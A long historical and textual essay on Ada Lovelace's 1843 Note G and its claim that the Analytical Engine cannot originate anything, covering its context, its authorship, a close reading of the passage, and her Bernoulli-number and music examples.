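# Ada Lovelace on whether the Analytical Engine can originate anything: text, context and meaning

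## The Analytical Engine and how Lovelace came to write about it

Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), an English countess and the only legitimate child of the poet Lord Byron, published one substantial scientific work. It appeared in London in 1843 and concerned the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that the mathematician Charles Babbage (1791–1871) designed but never built. Lovelace translated an article on the engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, and added seven notes of her own, lettered A to G. At the start of Note G she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

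Since the arrival of electronic computers, scientists and philosophers have often quoted those words on their own as an early judgment on whether machines can think. Lovelace was writing specifically about the Analytical Engine, at a bad time in Charles Babbage's career, and both facts help explain what she meant.

### The two engines

In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that people had calculated by hand. As the mistakes mounted, Babbage wished aloud that steam had done the calculations. Doron Swade, in a University of Oxford lecture (2015), treats this scene as the origin of Babbage's engines. Babbage then designed the Difference Engine, which made mathematical tables by repeated addition and did nothing else.

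Menabrea explained the principle with square numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences increase by 2 each time. Three dials set to 9, 5 and 2 can therefore continue the series. Adding the 2 to the 5 gives 7, the next difference, and adding the 7 to the 9 gives 16, the next square. Another round gives 9 and then 25. The method works for any polynomial. If the highest power of the variable is m, the mth differences are all equal, and m + 1 dials will produce the series. The method also works for many other functions, such as logarithms, because polynomials approximate them closely enough over a limited range. But the machine embodied only one theorem of analysis and could not handle the rest. In 1843, "analysis" meant the algebra of functions, series and the calculus, together with the rules for deriving one formula from another.

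Babbage conceived the Analytical Engine in 1834. In his autobiography, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), he divided it into two parts. The store holds numbers on columns of wheels, and the mill does arithmetic on numbers from the store. Punched cards control both parts. An operation card selects addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and three variable cards go with it, two for the columns that supply the numbers and one for the column that receives the result. Babbage took the idea of using cards from the Jacquard loom, where the holes in a string of pasteboard cards fix the pattern of the cloth. A weaver can change the colour of the threads without changing the pattern. In the same way, one set of cards would compute one formula for any numbers the user entered, and a different set would compute a different formula. According to Swade, the mill alone would have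 stood about 15 feet high, and an engine with a hundred columns in its store would have been 45 feet long.

The engine could also choose between courses of action. The Italian mathematician Mossotti told Babbage in 1840 that he could accept a machine doing arithmetic and even algebra, but could not see how it would make the judgment an inquiry sometimes needs, when two courses are open and the right one depends on results not yet known. Babbage answered with the example of finding the root of an equation. The engine tries one value after another until the result changes sign, and nobody can tell beforehand when that will happen. When a subtraction takes a number below zero, a carry runs up the column to the highest wheel and moves an arm there, which turns the cards on to the next set. The arm, he wrote, can "make any change which has previously been decided upon". The person who prepares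 the cards therefore need not know which course the engine will take, but must provide for every course and for the condition that selects it.

### From Turin to the Notes

Mossotti raised his difficulty in Turin, where Babbage had gone because he had little hope left at home. The British government began paying for the Difference Engine in 1823. *Charles Babbage, the Analytical Engine, and the Possibility of a 19th-Century Cognitive Science* (Christopher Green, 2001) reports that by 1833 Babbage had received over £17,000 and had not completed a machine. The government then suspended the project. Babbage kept the finished part, about a seventh of the engine, in his house and showed it to guests.

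Giovanni Plana, a leading Italian mathematician, invited Babbage to Turin. Babbage wanted Plana to report on the new engine to the Turin academy, so that its merits would not rest on "my own unsupported authority", a phrase Bruce Collier found in Babbage's correspondence (*The Little Engines that Could've*, 1970). For several mornings in September 1840, Babbage explained the engine to a small group, with his drawings hung round the room. Plana gave up the report, and Menabrea, who was younger, took it over. Babbage saw the result by October 1841 and told Plana that a report a year earlier might have helped him with the British government. Menabrea's memoir came out in French in a Geneva journal in October 1842.

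On 11 November 1842 Babbage met the Prime Minister, Sir Robert Peel, and spent more time attacking the government's conduct than describing his new engine. Peel's government formally withdrew its support. A story circulated that Peel wanted the Difference Engine, if anyone ever finished it, to calculate its own cost first.

Lovelace had known Babbage since June 1833, when she was seventeen, and had studied calculus with the mathematician Augustus De Morgan since 1840. The physicist Charles Wheatstone, a friend of both, asked her to translate the memoir. Rice (2024), in *An Enchantress of Number?*, dates the request to late 1842 and Green to February 1843, both around the time the funding ended. When Babbage heard of the translation, he asked why she had not written her own paper, then suggested that she add notes. She worked on them through the first half of 1843. The translation took up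 25 pages and her Notes 41, and they appeared together late that summer in *Scientific Memoirs*, a journal that brought foreign research to British readers.

The paper had to win people over, and both Babbage and Lovelace had reason to praise the machine highly. Green thinks Babbage wanted Lovelace chiefly for her rank, because ministers might listen if a countess backed the engine in print. He also needed readers to distinguish the new engine from the old one, which everyone who mattered in England knew had failed. In August 1843 Lovelace offered to take charge of the business of getting the new engine built if Babbage would confine himself to the technical work, but he turned her conditions down.

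They had as much reason to be careful. A government that had spent £17,000 on a fraction of one calculating machine was unlikely to believe a larger promise about another, and talk of a thinking machine would have been easy to ridicule. This motive is inferred from the circumstances. In Note G, Lovelace didn't mention money and gave a more general reason, that people tend to overrate a new thing and then undervalue it. But that summer she refused to print Babbage's protest against the government with the paper, which suggests that she thought about how the paper would sound to officials. Babbage published his grievances separately in the *Philosophical Magazine* (1843), blaming official indecision for keeping him from any agreement with other governments over the Analytical Engine.

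### What people were saying about the engines

Ten years before Note G, Lovelace's mother expressed the kind of exaggerated idea that it warns against. In June 1833 Lady Byron took her daughter to see the finished portion of the Difference Engine, and on the 21st she wrote to a family friend, Dr William King, that they had been to see "the thinking machine (for so it seems)". Toole (1992), who prints the passage in *Ada*, a collection of Lovelace's letters, comments that people commonly called such machines thinking machines. The words in brackets show that Lady Byron was reporting an impression, one that Babbage had encouraged. He set the machine to count up by ones, and at 10,000, though he had not touched it, the numbers began to rise by steadily growing steps. He had arranged the change in advance, but to a guest who did not know this, the machine would have seemed to make the change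 of its own accord. He later used much the same demonstration to argue that a miracle might be part of a law of nature that God had laid down from the start.

Babbage found it hard to avoid such language himself. In a paper finished on 26 December 1837 but not published until 1973, he added a footnote to excuse phrases such as "the engine knows". He wrote that the likeness between the machine's actions and those of a mind had "almost forced upon me the figurative employment of the same terms", and that the alternative was a series of long circumlocutions. He explained that "the engine knows" means that one of several possible results has occurred, and that a part has moved in consequence and makes the engine continue in a way already set. He later described the same mechanism in his answer to Mossotti, so the account in his autobiography does not depend on hindsight.

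Babbage was not always so sober. In his autobiography he told how the engine would stop and ring a bell when it needed a logarithm, and ring a louder one if the attendant brought the wrong card. The engine would check the card by a simple subtraction. Collier observes that Babbage liked the story partly because, without that explanation, it gave the engine very peculiar powers. Readers in 1843 could not consult the 1837 footnote, but they could read Menabrea's memoir, where he called the machine "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton". Lovelace had translated that sentence before she wrote Note G.

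### Babbage's statement of 1841

The closest parallel to Lovelace's words comes from Babbage, in another description of the engine that he began on 7 October 1841, days after writing to Plana about Menabrea's draft. After setting out what the engine would do, he wrote that it "cannot invent" and "must derive from human intellect those laws which it puts in force". It could only carry out, faster and without error, operations that a person might carry out by hand.

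He qualified this at once. By saving time, the engine would make possible some calculations that were too long and costly for anyone to attempt. It would also do work that no one had ever tried by hand, such as eliminating a variable between two equations of the sixth degree. The people giving the commands would supply the laws of the procedure, but they would not have to go through the steps first. In Babbage's usage, then, a machine that cannot invent may still produce results that nobody has seen before. Lovelace used the same point in July 1843, when she asked him for material on the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in analysis. She wanted an example of something the engine could work out "without having been worked out by human head & hands first", as she put it in a letter that Rice quotes.

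Babbage's statement "It cannot invent" is dated to 1841, but if he wrote it in 1869, he might have been echoing Lovelace. Green sets it beside Lovelace's passage in a footnote, quoting it from the 1990 printing of Collier's thesis. Collier read it in the papers that Babbage's friend Harry Wilmot Buxton preserved, and he warns that he adjusted the punctuation and spelling of the manuscripts he quotes. Buxton's granddaughter deposited the papers in Oxford in 1939. The volume Collier cites appears to be MS Buxton 7, now online through the History of Science Museum's *The Babbage Archive Project* (2024). Collier calls the paper "Of the Analytical Engine", but *Items in the History of Science Museum, Oxford*, a list of the volume's contents, gives that title to a piece of 1869 and names the 1841 paper "Sketch of the principles of the Analytical Engine".

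Collier's date is still probably right. He cites an 1869 paper from the same volume separately, gives the exact day Babbage began the earlier one, and fits it into that week's correspondence. He may have confused two similar titles, which is an easier mistake than misdating a manuscript by 28 years.

### Who wrote the passage

If Babbage had the thought in 1841, the warning in Note G might be his, and Lovelace might only have written it down for him. Collier leans somewhat toward this view. He grants that she understood the general character of the engine and expressed it well, but holds that the ideas were Babbage's and that she never claimed otherwise. Others have gone further. The historian Allan Bromley concluded in 1990 that her letters show she lacked the knowledge to prepare a program for the engine. The biographer Dorothy Stein doubted her grasp of mathematics altogether, citing among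 other things an 1835 letter in which Lovelace could not derive the formulas for the sine and cosine of a difference from those for a sum. A student today would do so by substituting a negative angle. Rice replies that her textbook never mentioned negative angles, and that she wrote the letter five years before her lessons with De Morgan.

Most of this dispute concerns algebra and programming, and the opening of Note G contains neither. Someone with a weak grasp of trigonometric identities could still write two paragraphs on what a machine can and cannot do.

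The direct evidence favours Lovelace. Each of the Notes carries her initials, A.A.L., and she told Babbage in July 1843 that she wanted them there so that readers could connect the Notes with anything else she might publish. Babbage recalled in his autobiography that they had discussed possible illustrations and he had suggested several, "but the selection was entirely her own". He also credited her with the algebra, except for the Bernoulli numbers, which he had offered to work out to save her trouble. She sent his version back after finding "a grave mistake" in it. He was writing more than twenty years later about a friend who had died, and he was not writing specifically about the opening of Note G. Still, he claimed no credit for her prose, although he was usually quick to claim it for his engines.

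The letters of that summer are better evidence, because neither Lovelace nor Babbage was writing for posterity. Babbage corrected her on technical matters, such as how many columns a variable card could call on at once, but he treated the more philosophical pages differently. On 2 July he praised the general view of the engine in Note A and begged her not to alter it. She complained that he had changed phrases in her manuscripts and muddled the sense, and told him to leave her corrections alone. On 28 July she reported that the first part of Note G, up to and including the table, had gone missing at his house or at the printer's. She told him that if it did not turn up she would have to write a replacement, though she could not recall the original exactly. Unless she later rearranged the note, the missing sheets included the passage about originating. She wrote of them as her own composition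 and did not ask Babbage for the words.

None of this makes the thought original to her. She had talked with Babbage about his engines for ten years and had just translated Menabrea's remark that the machine "acts according to the laws imposed upon it". It is uncertain whether she also saw the 1841 paper. Green prints the two statements together but says only that the comparison is interesting. They share an idea but very little wording. Babbage read the Notes before they went to press and could have objected, so he presumably agreed with what she wrote. His agreement doesn't show that he dictated Note G, since Menabrea had published the same view a year earlier and nobody supposes that he dictated it. Three people who understood the machine described its limit in much the same way, and Lovelace could have arrived at the idea in any of several ways.

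## What the passage says, clause by clause

Lovelace attached Note G to one sentence near the end of Menabrea's memoir, which says that the engine is not "the being that reflects", but that one may regard it as "the being which executes the conceptions of intelligence". Leading up to that sentence, Menabrea explained that the engine works out coefficients according to laws that people dictate to it, and that "the interpretation of formulæ and of results is beyond its province", except for any interpretation that the machine's own symbols can express.

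Menabrea had already given an example of what he meant by interpretation. He took a fraction whose numerator is a product of even numbers and whose denominator is a product of odd ones. Its value approaches π as the number of factors grows. The engine could compute the fraction for any finite number of factors, but it could not determine that the infinite product equals π, because it would then have "to interpret a result not of itself evident". A mathematician who knows this and foresees the infinite case can prepare a card that puts π directly on the right column.

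Lovelace adopted Menabrea's terms. He had named something outside the engine's "province", she named what lies inside it, and his "executes" became her "executive faculties". People around Babbage used "executive" in its political sense, for the branch of government that carries out laws. In 1840 Plana told Babbage that the "legislative department" of analysis had been "all powerful" and the executive "all feeble", and that the engine seemed to offer the same control over both. He meant that mathematicians could find the laws but could not always carry out the calculations those laws required. Babbage wrote in 1864 that he still could not state the engine's object more clearly than Plana had. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), called the engine the "executive right-hand of abstract algebra", so she had the same division of labour in mind well before Note G. An executive does not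 make the laws it carries out, and her denial that the engine originates anything applies that idea to mathematics.

### The warning

Lovelace opened the note by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She thought that people first "overrate" what already strikes them as remarkable, and then, when they discover that their notions went too far, "undervalue the true state of the case" by "a sort of natural reaction". Part of the harm in exaggeration, then, is that disappointed admirers will dismiss what the machine really can do. To avoid this, she had to state the machine's powers as fully as its limits, and she did both in the sentences that follow.

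Quotations often lose this balance. In her introduction to a reprint of the note in Lovelace and Krysa's *Ada Lovelace*, Joasia Krysa quotes the opening caution, replaces the sentence about the two errors with an ellipsis, and presents the rest as Lovelace's "reservations". Without that sentence, Lovelace seems to warn only against expecting too much.

### "No pretensions whatever to originate"

The 1843 offprint reads "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing", with "any thing" as two words. Modern editors usually print "anything", which doesn't change the meaning.

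"Pretensions" means claims here, with no suggestion of vanity. Lovelace used the verb "pretend" in the same way in her translation of Menabrea. He had not had time to ask Babbage how the engine would handle plus and minus signs, so he proposed his own method and added "I do not pretend here to expose the method he uses", meaning that he did not claim to. In Note A, Lovelace discussed how much originality the Difference Engine could "be fairly entitled to claim". Since a machine makes no claims for itself, she was rejecting a claim that its admirers might make for it, which fits the warning she had just given.

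Two sentences later, Lovelace described the machine itself, writing that it has "no power" of anticipating truths. So even if the earlier sentence means only that nobody claims the engine originates anything, the passage does not leave open whether it does.

People who quote the sentence often alter it. Alan Turing's 1950 version, as reproduced in Quotewise's *Ada Lovelace*, leaves out "whatever", which makes the denial a little less emphatic. Delacroix's *What got lost in translation* (2021) has "no pretension" in the singular, and its title puts "Babbage's Engine cannot originate anything" in quotation marks, as if Lovelace had written it. "Cannot" is a fair summary of Lovelace's view, but it hides that she was disclaiming a pretension on the engine's behalf.

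The meaning of "originate" matters more. The passage does not define it, but the verb appears elsewhere in the publication. In Lovelace's translation, Menabrea proposes to recall Babbage's first attempts at a calculating machine and "the circumstances in which they originated", meaning where they came from. In Note A, Lovelace finds "originality" in Babbage's idea of using Jacquard's cards to direct a calculating machine. In this usage, to originate something is to be its source. The engine is not the source of its results in that sense, because they come from the laws and numbers that people have put into it.

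Some readers give "originate" a stronger meaning. *Reading Note G*, an article in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, treats the engine's inability to originate as a sign of its "lack of sentience", but Lovelace mentioned neither feeling nor awareness in the passage. The article more convincingly connects the passage with Menabrea's description of the machine as an automaton. Delacroix argues that originating something takes "creative autonomy", the ability to reinterpret what others expect, and not just skill in carrying out a task. That may be a good account of originality in people, but Lovelace didn't need so demanding a standard, since the engine she was describing got all its procedures from its cards.

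### "Whatever we know how to order it to perform"

The next sentence is "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Taken literally, this is a sufficient condition: if we know how to order a task, the engine can do it. That was a very large claim for an unbuilt machine. Lovelace did not write "only", although a common paraphrase is that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. The limit comes from the sentences on either side and from the words "know how". To order the engine to do something, a person must have a procedure and be able to break it into steps that cards can direct.

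Menabrea showed what this involves by multiplying two expressions:

(ax^m + bx^n)(Ax^p + Bx^q)

The product has four terms. The middle two contain x^(m+q) and x^(n+p), and should be combined if those powers are equal. A person can see this at a glance, but the engine needs cards that make it subtract one exponent from the other. If the remainder is zero, further cards bring the coefficients aB and bA to the mill and add them. Someone has translated what a person would notice into a subtraction and a rule for what to do if the result is zero. Menabrea concluded that the cards can reproduce all the operations by which the intellect reaches a determinate result, provided that those operations are "capable of being precisely defined".

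Lovelace's sentence states much the same condition in plainer words. Babbage gave a similar condition that September in his statement for the *Philosophical Magazine*, which his son reprinted in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889). He wrote that the engine's object was to work out the development of "all formulae whose laws are known".

As in Babbage's account of 1841, the people giving the orders need not have done the calculation first. Lovelace had just written in Note F that it is enough to know which operations to perform, and in what order. The limit on what the engine can do can also expand, because in Note A she described its powers as "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis itself". A mathematician who finds a new method therefore adds to what the engine can do without changing the machine.

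Turing added "her italics" to his quotation, which suggests that the original had emphasis that plain copies lose. Transcriptions that keep it put "originate", "know how to order it", "follow", "anticipating" and "available" in italics. Without the italics, a reader may stress "whatever" in "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and take the sentence as a boast. The italics move the stress to the condition that we know how to order it. They also mark "follow" and "anticipating" as a pair, although the "but" between them does that anyway.

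### Following and anticipating

Lovelace continued that the engine "can follow analysis" but "has no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She had used "follow" in Note A to describe a case in which the cards carry the laws for eliminating one variable between two equations. The engine "would follow out those laws" and finally give an equation in the remaining variable.

"Anticipating" can mean foreseeing something or reaching it before somebody else does. That example rules out the second meaning, because the equation that comes out of an elimination is itself an analytical relation, and possibly one that no mathematician has seen. Lovelace probably meant that the engine cannot foresee a relation before working through the steps that lead to it, and so cannot choose its steps in order to reach it. In Menabrea's example, the engine could multiply factors for years without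 anything in its mechanism indicating that the answer was π.

"Anticipate" also had a technical use in Babbage's workshop. The editor's list of engravings, printed before the memoir in the same publication, includes a mechanism "for carrying the tens (by anticipation)" and a chain of wires "for anticipating carriage".

The mechanism dealt with the time taken by carrying in ordinary addition. Suppose the engine adds 5 to 3,997. The units wheel passes 9 and sends a carry to the tens wheel. The tens wheel stands at 9, so it turns to 0 and sends a carry to the hundreds wheel, which also turns from 9 to 0 and sends a carry to the thousands wheel, giving 4,002. If each carry has to wait for the one before it, a number with fifty digits can take a long time. But the positions of the wheels determine all the carries in advance. A wheel that has passed 9 sends a carry, a wheel standing at 9 passes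 on any carry it receives, and a wheel at a lower figure that receives a carry goes up by one and stops the chain. A mechanism that responds to these positions can make every carry at once.

Babbage drew twenty or thirty designs in which the carries followed one another before he gave up on the principle. He decided that only "teaching the Engine to foresee and then to act upon that foresight" would work. His chief assistant gently doubted that it was possible. Babbage went to his library and returned about three hours later with a mechanism. Many years later, the assistant told him that he had feared for his employer's sanity. With the new mechanism, an addition took nine units of time for the digits and one for all the carries, however long the numbers were, plus a few units for setting up.

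Lovelace denied that the engine could anticipate truths of analysis, although Babbage had designed it to anticipate carries. The present positions of the wheels determine every carry, and three cases cover every wheel, so Babbage could work out the rule once and build it into the design. But no arrangement of the wheels shows that a certain fraction tends to π. A person has to suspect it and prove it, and nobody in 1843 could have put a general procedure for making such discoveries on a set of cards.

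Lovelace may have added "analytical relations or truths" partly to keep these two kinds of foresight apart. This is an inference from the shared vocabulary, since she does not mention the carrying mechanism in the passage. A footnote to her translation gives the inference some support. Menabrea had written that the engine must exclude all trial and guesswork, and she objected that it can sometimes be "feeling about to discover" which of several possible events has occurred, and can then shape its course accordingly. So she was willing to describe the engine as discovering an event in its own calculation.

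The quotations page of the University of St Andrews' *Ada Lovelace* misquotes this clause, obscuring its meaning by giving "analytical revelations or truths" instead of "analytical relations or truths". In mathematics, a relation is a connection between quantities of the kind expressed by an equation. "Revelations" suggests inspiration, which makes a remark about algebra sound like one about genius.

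### Making knowledge available

Lovelace then said that the engine's task is "to assist us in making available what we are already acquainted with". *Reading Note G* points out that people often leave this sentence out. The article compares the engine to a clerk taking dictation, who can only make available what a human being has "already dictated". The engine does follow instructions as a clerk would, but the comparison understates what it would produce. A clerk's copy contains only what the author said, whereas the engine's user supplies a law and some numbers and gets back values that the user may not have been able to calculate otherwise.

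Note F has an example of knowledge that was not available in this sense. Astronomers had a theory of the moon's motion, but they needed hundreds of coefficients to turn it into predictions. Lovelace cited a comparison of about 295 coefficients as calculated by three astronomers, Bürg, Damoiseau and Burckhardt. Only 101 agreed exactly, and fourteen differed even in sign. Some of the disagreement might have come from the observations, but she thought faulty calculation was the more common cause, and that the engine would remove it. Menabrea had the same problem in mind when he complained that many precious observations "remain practically barren" because nobody has the power to compute their results.

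Later in Note G she described how the engine could differentiate a function, that is, find its rate of change. It could go through the steps of finding the limit. Or, if the user already knew the formula for the rate of change, the cards could direct the engine to calculate it, which would take only multiplication. The rate of change of ax^n, for example, is anx^(n−1). If a is 3, n is 2 and x is 5, one set of cards gives the value of the function, 75, and another gives its rate of change, 30.

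### What quotations usually leave out

Most quotations stop at "acquainted with", but Lovelace went on to say that the engine was also likely to have an "indirect and reciprocal influence on science itself". Before the engine can use a formula, someone has to rearrange it to suit the machine. She thought that this work would lead mathematicians to see many subjects in new lights and investigate them more deeply. A new way of recording mathematical truths for use would "again react on the more theoretical phase of the subject". She called this consequence "decidedly indirect" and "somewhat speculative", in keeping with her own warning about exaggeration.

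Her work on the Notes contains a small example of this, though she did not present it as one. In Note E she needed a compact way to show that the engine must repeat a group of operations, so she borrowed the summation sign Σ from mathematics. In her formulas, Σ means that the engine must turn the cards back to an earlier position and run them again, and the limits attached to the sign give the number of repetitions. She described this as "a similar new application of the language of the higher mathematics".

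Babbage made a bolder prediction in his autobiography. Once an Analytical Engine existed, he wrote, it would "necessarily guide the future course of the science", because people would always ask which method of calculation let the machine reach a result fastest. He expected the engine to change which methods mathematicians preferred, while Lovelace expected it to improve their understanding of their subject. In both accounts people have the new ideas, so neither conflicts with her denial that the engine originates anything. But the denial alone leaves out her expectation that the engine would help mathematicians make discoveries.

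She then returned to the engine's executive faculties and asked whether they were "really even able to follow analysis in its whole extent". She admitted that only "the actual existence of the engine, and actual experience of its practical results" would satisfy everyone. Instead of offering proof, she listed what the engine can do. It performs the four operations of arithmetic on any quantity of numbers of any size, combines them in unlimited ways, applies the laws of algebraic signs, substitutes one formula for another, and changes its processes when a specified event occurs.

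The admission changes the emphasis of the earlier clauses. Modern readers tend to treat "It can follow analysis" as the modest half of its sentence and argue about the half on anticipating. In 1843, the claim that the engine could follow analysis was the more contentious one. Lovelace knew that many mathematicians would doubt it, while few would have needed persuading that a machine of brass wheels could not foresee a theorem.

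## What else Lovelace wrote about the engine and the mind

Lovelace ended Note G with a long example of the engine following analysis, a computation of the Bernoulli numbers. It is in the same note as the passage, so it is a good guide to how much she thought a machine could do without originating anything.

### The Bernoulli numbers

Lovelace had met these numbers during her studies with De Morgan. In a letter to him that the Clay Mathematics Institute (2023) has put online, she mentioned looking them up because of an article called "Operation". In Note G, Lovelace defined them through a series:

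x/(e^x − 1) = 1 − x/2 + B1·x²/2 + B3·x⁴/(2·3·4) + B5·x⁶/(2·3·4·5·6) + …

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Mathematicians now number the sequence differently, and her B7 is the modern B8. Multiplying both sides by (e^x − 1)/x, which is the series 1 + x/2 + x²/(2·3) + …, leaves 1 on the left. On the right, the terms in each power of x must therefore cancel. For the power x^(2n), after clearing fractions, this gives an equation connecting each Bernoulli number with the earlier ones:

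0 = −(1/2)·(2n − 1)/(2n + 1) + (2n/2)·B1 + [2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2)/(2·3·4)]·B3 + … + B(2n−1)

When n is 1, the equation is 0 = −1/6 + B1, so B1 is 1/6. When n is 2, it is 0 = −3/10 + 2·B1 + B3, which makes B3 equal to −1/30. The next round gives 1/42 for B5. Lovelace's table covers the fourth round, where n is 4:

0 = −7/18 + 4·B1 + 14·B3 + (28/3)·B5 + B7

With the earlier values put in, the first four terms are −7/18, 2/3, −7/15 and 2/9. They add up to 1/30, so B7 is −1/30.

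People did all the mathematical thinking here. They found the series, saw that the powers of x must cancel, and turned that fact into an equation a machine could use. Lovelace chose a more roundabout formula than she needed, to show what the engine could do. The engine would do the arithmetic, add 1 to n and begin again. By her count, 25 operation cards would be enough however far the calculation went.

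The value −1/30 was already known. Jakob Bernoulli had worked out the first ten numbers by 1713, according to Stephen Wolfram (2015), in *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace*. But with the same cards, the engine could go on to calculate numbers that nobody had worked out. Lovelace had wanted the example for this reason when she wrote to Babbage on 10 July 1843, asking for one that no human head and hands had worked out first. Her next sentence, according to the full transcription in *Yet another Lovelace letter*, was "Give me the necessary data & formulae," so she still needed a person to supply the formula, even though nobody had to know the answer.

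She also used the phrase "human head" in Note A, when comparing the two engines. The Difference Engine can extend a table only after the first entries have been calculated "by a human head". The Analytical Engine needs arbitrary starting numbers and a list of operations. The letter's claim is therefore about how much preparation the new engine would save, which is consistent with her denial that the engine originates anything.

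Lovelace also anticipated the objection that somebody still has to do some analysis to prepare the cards, and that "the cards may give it wrong orders". She agreed, but replied that there was less room for error in listing operations than in working out numbers. Her own table contains an error of this kind. Wolfram points out that the fraction in the fourth operation is upside down, so the engine would divide 9 by 7 instead of 7 by 9. If it followed that line and did everything else in the formula correctly, it would give B7 as 139/630. A mathematician who knew the sequence would see the mistake at once, but the engine would go on to the next number.

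### Known laws and invented laws

Some of Lovelace's larger claims seem at first to conflict with her denial in Note G that the Analytical Engine can originate anything, but the passage in Note A supports that denial when read in full. She wrote there that "no finite line of demarcation" limits what the engine can do, and in the next sentence she made its powers co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis. On this account, every extension of the engine's powers comes from people.

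A footnote to Note G shows that "co-extensive" was slightly too strong. Mathematicians of the time routinely reasoned about quantities that shrink without end, but Lovelace wrote of the engine that such quantities lie "absolutely beyond the sphere of its powers". Suppose the engine has to find how fast x² is changing when x is 5. If x increases by 0.1, the average rate is 10.1, and if x increases by 0.01, it is 10.01. The engine could keep trying smaller increases, but it couldn't conclude that the rate is exactly 10. Somebody would have to give it the rule that the rate is 2x. So the engine could use some known laws of analysis only after people had put them into another form.

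In Note E, Lovelace described the engine's main object as putting into numbers formulas "already known to us, or whose laws of formation are known to us". The second half of that phrase helps explain her statement that the engine makes available "what we are already acquainted with", which, taken alone, could mean that the engine only repeats known results. In Note E, it is enough to know the law by which a formula is built up, even if nobody has written the formula out.

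In Note F, for example, Lovelace calculated that eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations would take 330 rounds of two multiplications and a subtraction. Three operation cards, used repeatedly, would direct every round. The person preparing the cards would need to understand one round and know how often to repeat it, but might have no idea of the final result. Lovelace thought this might give the engine a value "almost incalculable in its possible ultimate results", because science would need some quantities that were too laborious to work out by hand.

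At the end of Note F, she wrote that "we might even invent laws" for series arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She gave no example, but a simple one starts with 1 and 1 and makes each new term the product of the last two, plus 1. The series runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 7, 22, 155, and hardly anyone who invented the rule could give the twentieth term without working it out.

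If "originate" meant producing something new and unexpected, Note F would contradict Note G, which begins immediately afterwards. Lovelace evidently saw no contradiction. In her sentence, "we" both invent the laws and use the engine to deduce the results. Note F therefore leaves room for the engine to produce surprising results, and makes it more likely that she was denying in Note G that the engine is the source of the laws behind them.

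Lovelace thought the idea would "hardly perhaps" be of great practical use, and ranked it as "a kind of philosophical amusement". She complained that the results would be useless, but never suggested that they would not be new.

### Music

The example modern readers most often set against Lovelace's denial that the engine can originate anything comes from Note A. She used the word "operation" for any process that changes how two or more things are related, which she said covered every subject in the universe. Babbage designed the engine to operate on numbers, but she thought it might also act on other things if the abstract science of operations could express their relations to one another and if they could be adapted to the engine's notation and mechanism. If the relations of pitched sounds in harmony met both conditions, she wrote, "the engine might compose elaborate and scientific pieces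 of music" of any length or complexity.

Lovelace played music herself, and in another letter to De Morgan she reported a lesson every morning and an hour or two of harp practice. She did not explain how the engine would handle notes, but part of the idea is simple. If the keys of a piano are numbered in order, starting with C as 0, then E is 4 and G is 7. Adding 5 to each gives 5, 9 and 12, which are F, A and the next C. The engine could therefore move a chord up the keyboard by addition.

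*Reading Note G* treats the music example as countering the idea that the engine only helps us make available what we already know. That conclusion is hasty, because somebody would first have to reduce harmony to rules and put them on cards, just as somebody had to find the equation for the Bernoulli numbers. Lovelace probably used "scientific" to mean that the pieces would follow the theory of harmony. With the rules on cards, the engine could compose music that nobody had heard, as it could compute a Bernoulli number that nobody had calculated.

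Music raises a difficulty that the Bernoulli numbers do not. Lovelace's equation allows only one value for B7, but the rules of harmony usually allow several chords to follow a given one, so there has to be some way of choosing between them. A person could make the choices in advance, or give the engine a further rule for choosing, or have it work through every permitted sequence and then pick out the good ones. She did not say which she had in mind. In each case the procedure comes from a person, so her claim that the engine originates nothing still holds. Her clause about "what we are already acquainted with", which summed up the engine's work in mathematics, fits music less well, because knowing harmony doesn't tell anyone which of the permitted pieces will be worth hearing.

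Lovelace also qualified the suggestion with "supposing" and "might", so it is weak evidence that she thought of the engine as a composer in the full human sense. It is better evidence that the wider view of the engine was her own. She wrote that she did not know whether Babbage had ever seen his invention as an illustration of the science of operations, but that the idea had "forcibly occurred to ourselves", writing "ourselves" for "myself" as authors then did.

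### Guesswork and thinking

Menabrea wrote that the engine could not use guesswork because it does not think. He gave the example of long division, in which a person working by hand guesses how many times one number goes into another and corrects the guess if it is wrong. Babbage had to find a way to divide without guessing.

Lovelace's footnote about the engine "feeling about" was a reply to this argument. Fourmilab's online edition, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, labels the footnote as the translator's. The note begins with a warning not to take Menabrea's remark "in too unqualified a manner". Lovelace attached it to his sentence about guesswork, correcting his conclusion. She put no footnote on the next sentence, where he gave his reason by calling the machine an automaton and denying that it thinks.

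The Bernoulli computation shows what she meant by feeling. The engine must stop adding terms at a point that depends on n, and one column, V10, keeps count. Lovelace describes the engine as choosing between two courses "by feeling for the value of n", which it does by subtraction. When n is 4, subtracting 1 leaves 3, so the engine continues. Later subtractions leave 2 and then 1. When the column reaches 0, the engine stores the result and prepares for the next Bernoulli number. Lovelace called the first of these subtractions an "experimental operation".

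This is trial of a sort, and Babbage's method of finding roots was a clearer example, so she was right to correct Menabrea. But in both cases the person preparing the cards has provided for every outcome, and the engine detects only whether a column stands at zero. The footnote does not weaken her denial that the engine can originate anything, but it does rule out reading "follow" to mean that the engine is confined to a single fixed sequence of steps.

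She mentioned thinking machines directly only once, in a difficult sentence in Note A. She wrote that she was not aware of anybody ever having proposed anything like the Analytical Engine as something that could really be built, any more than the idea of "a thinking or of a reasoning machine". By "any more than", she meant that nobody had seriously proposed either. A hopeful reader may take the sentence to mean that the engine is a thinking machine, or the first step towards one, but the grammar does not require that. She also doesn't say that a thinking machine is impossible. The sentence is too ambiguous to count for much on either side.

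Her other remarks in Note A are bolder. She wrote that the engine establishes "a uniting link" between the operations of matter and "abstract mental processes". She also spoke of mathematical processes passing through the human brain "instead of through the medium of inanimate mechanism", as though the same process could pass through either. These remarks suggest that she thought machines had something in common with minds. She accepted that a machine could do work that had until then been mental. In Note G she addressed the separate question of whether it could find that work for itself.

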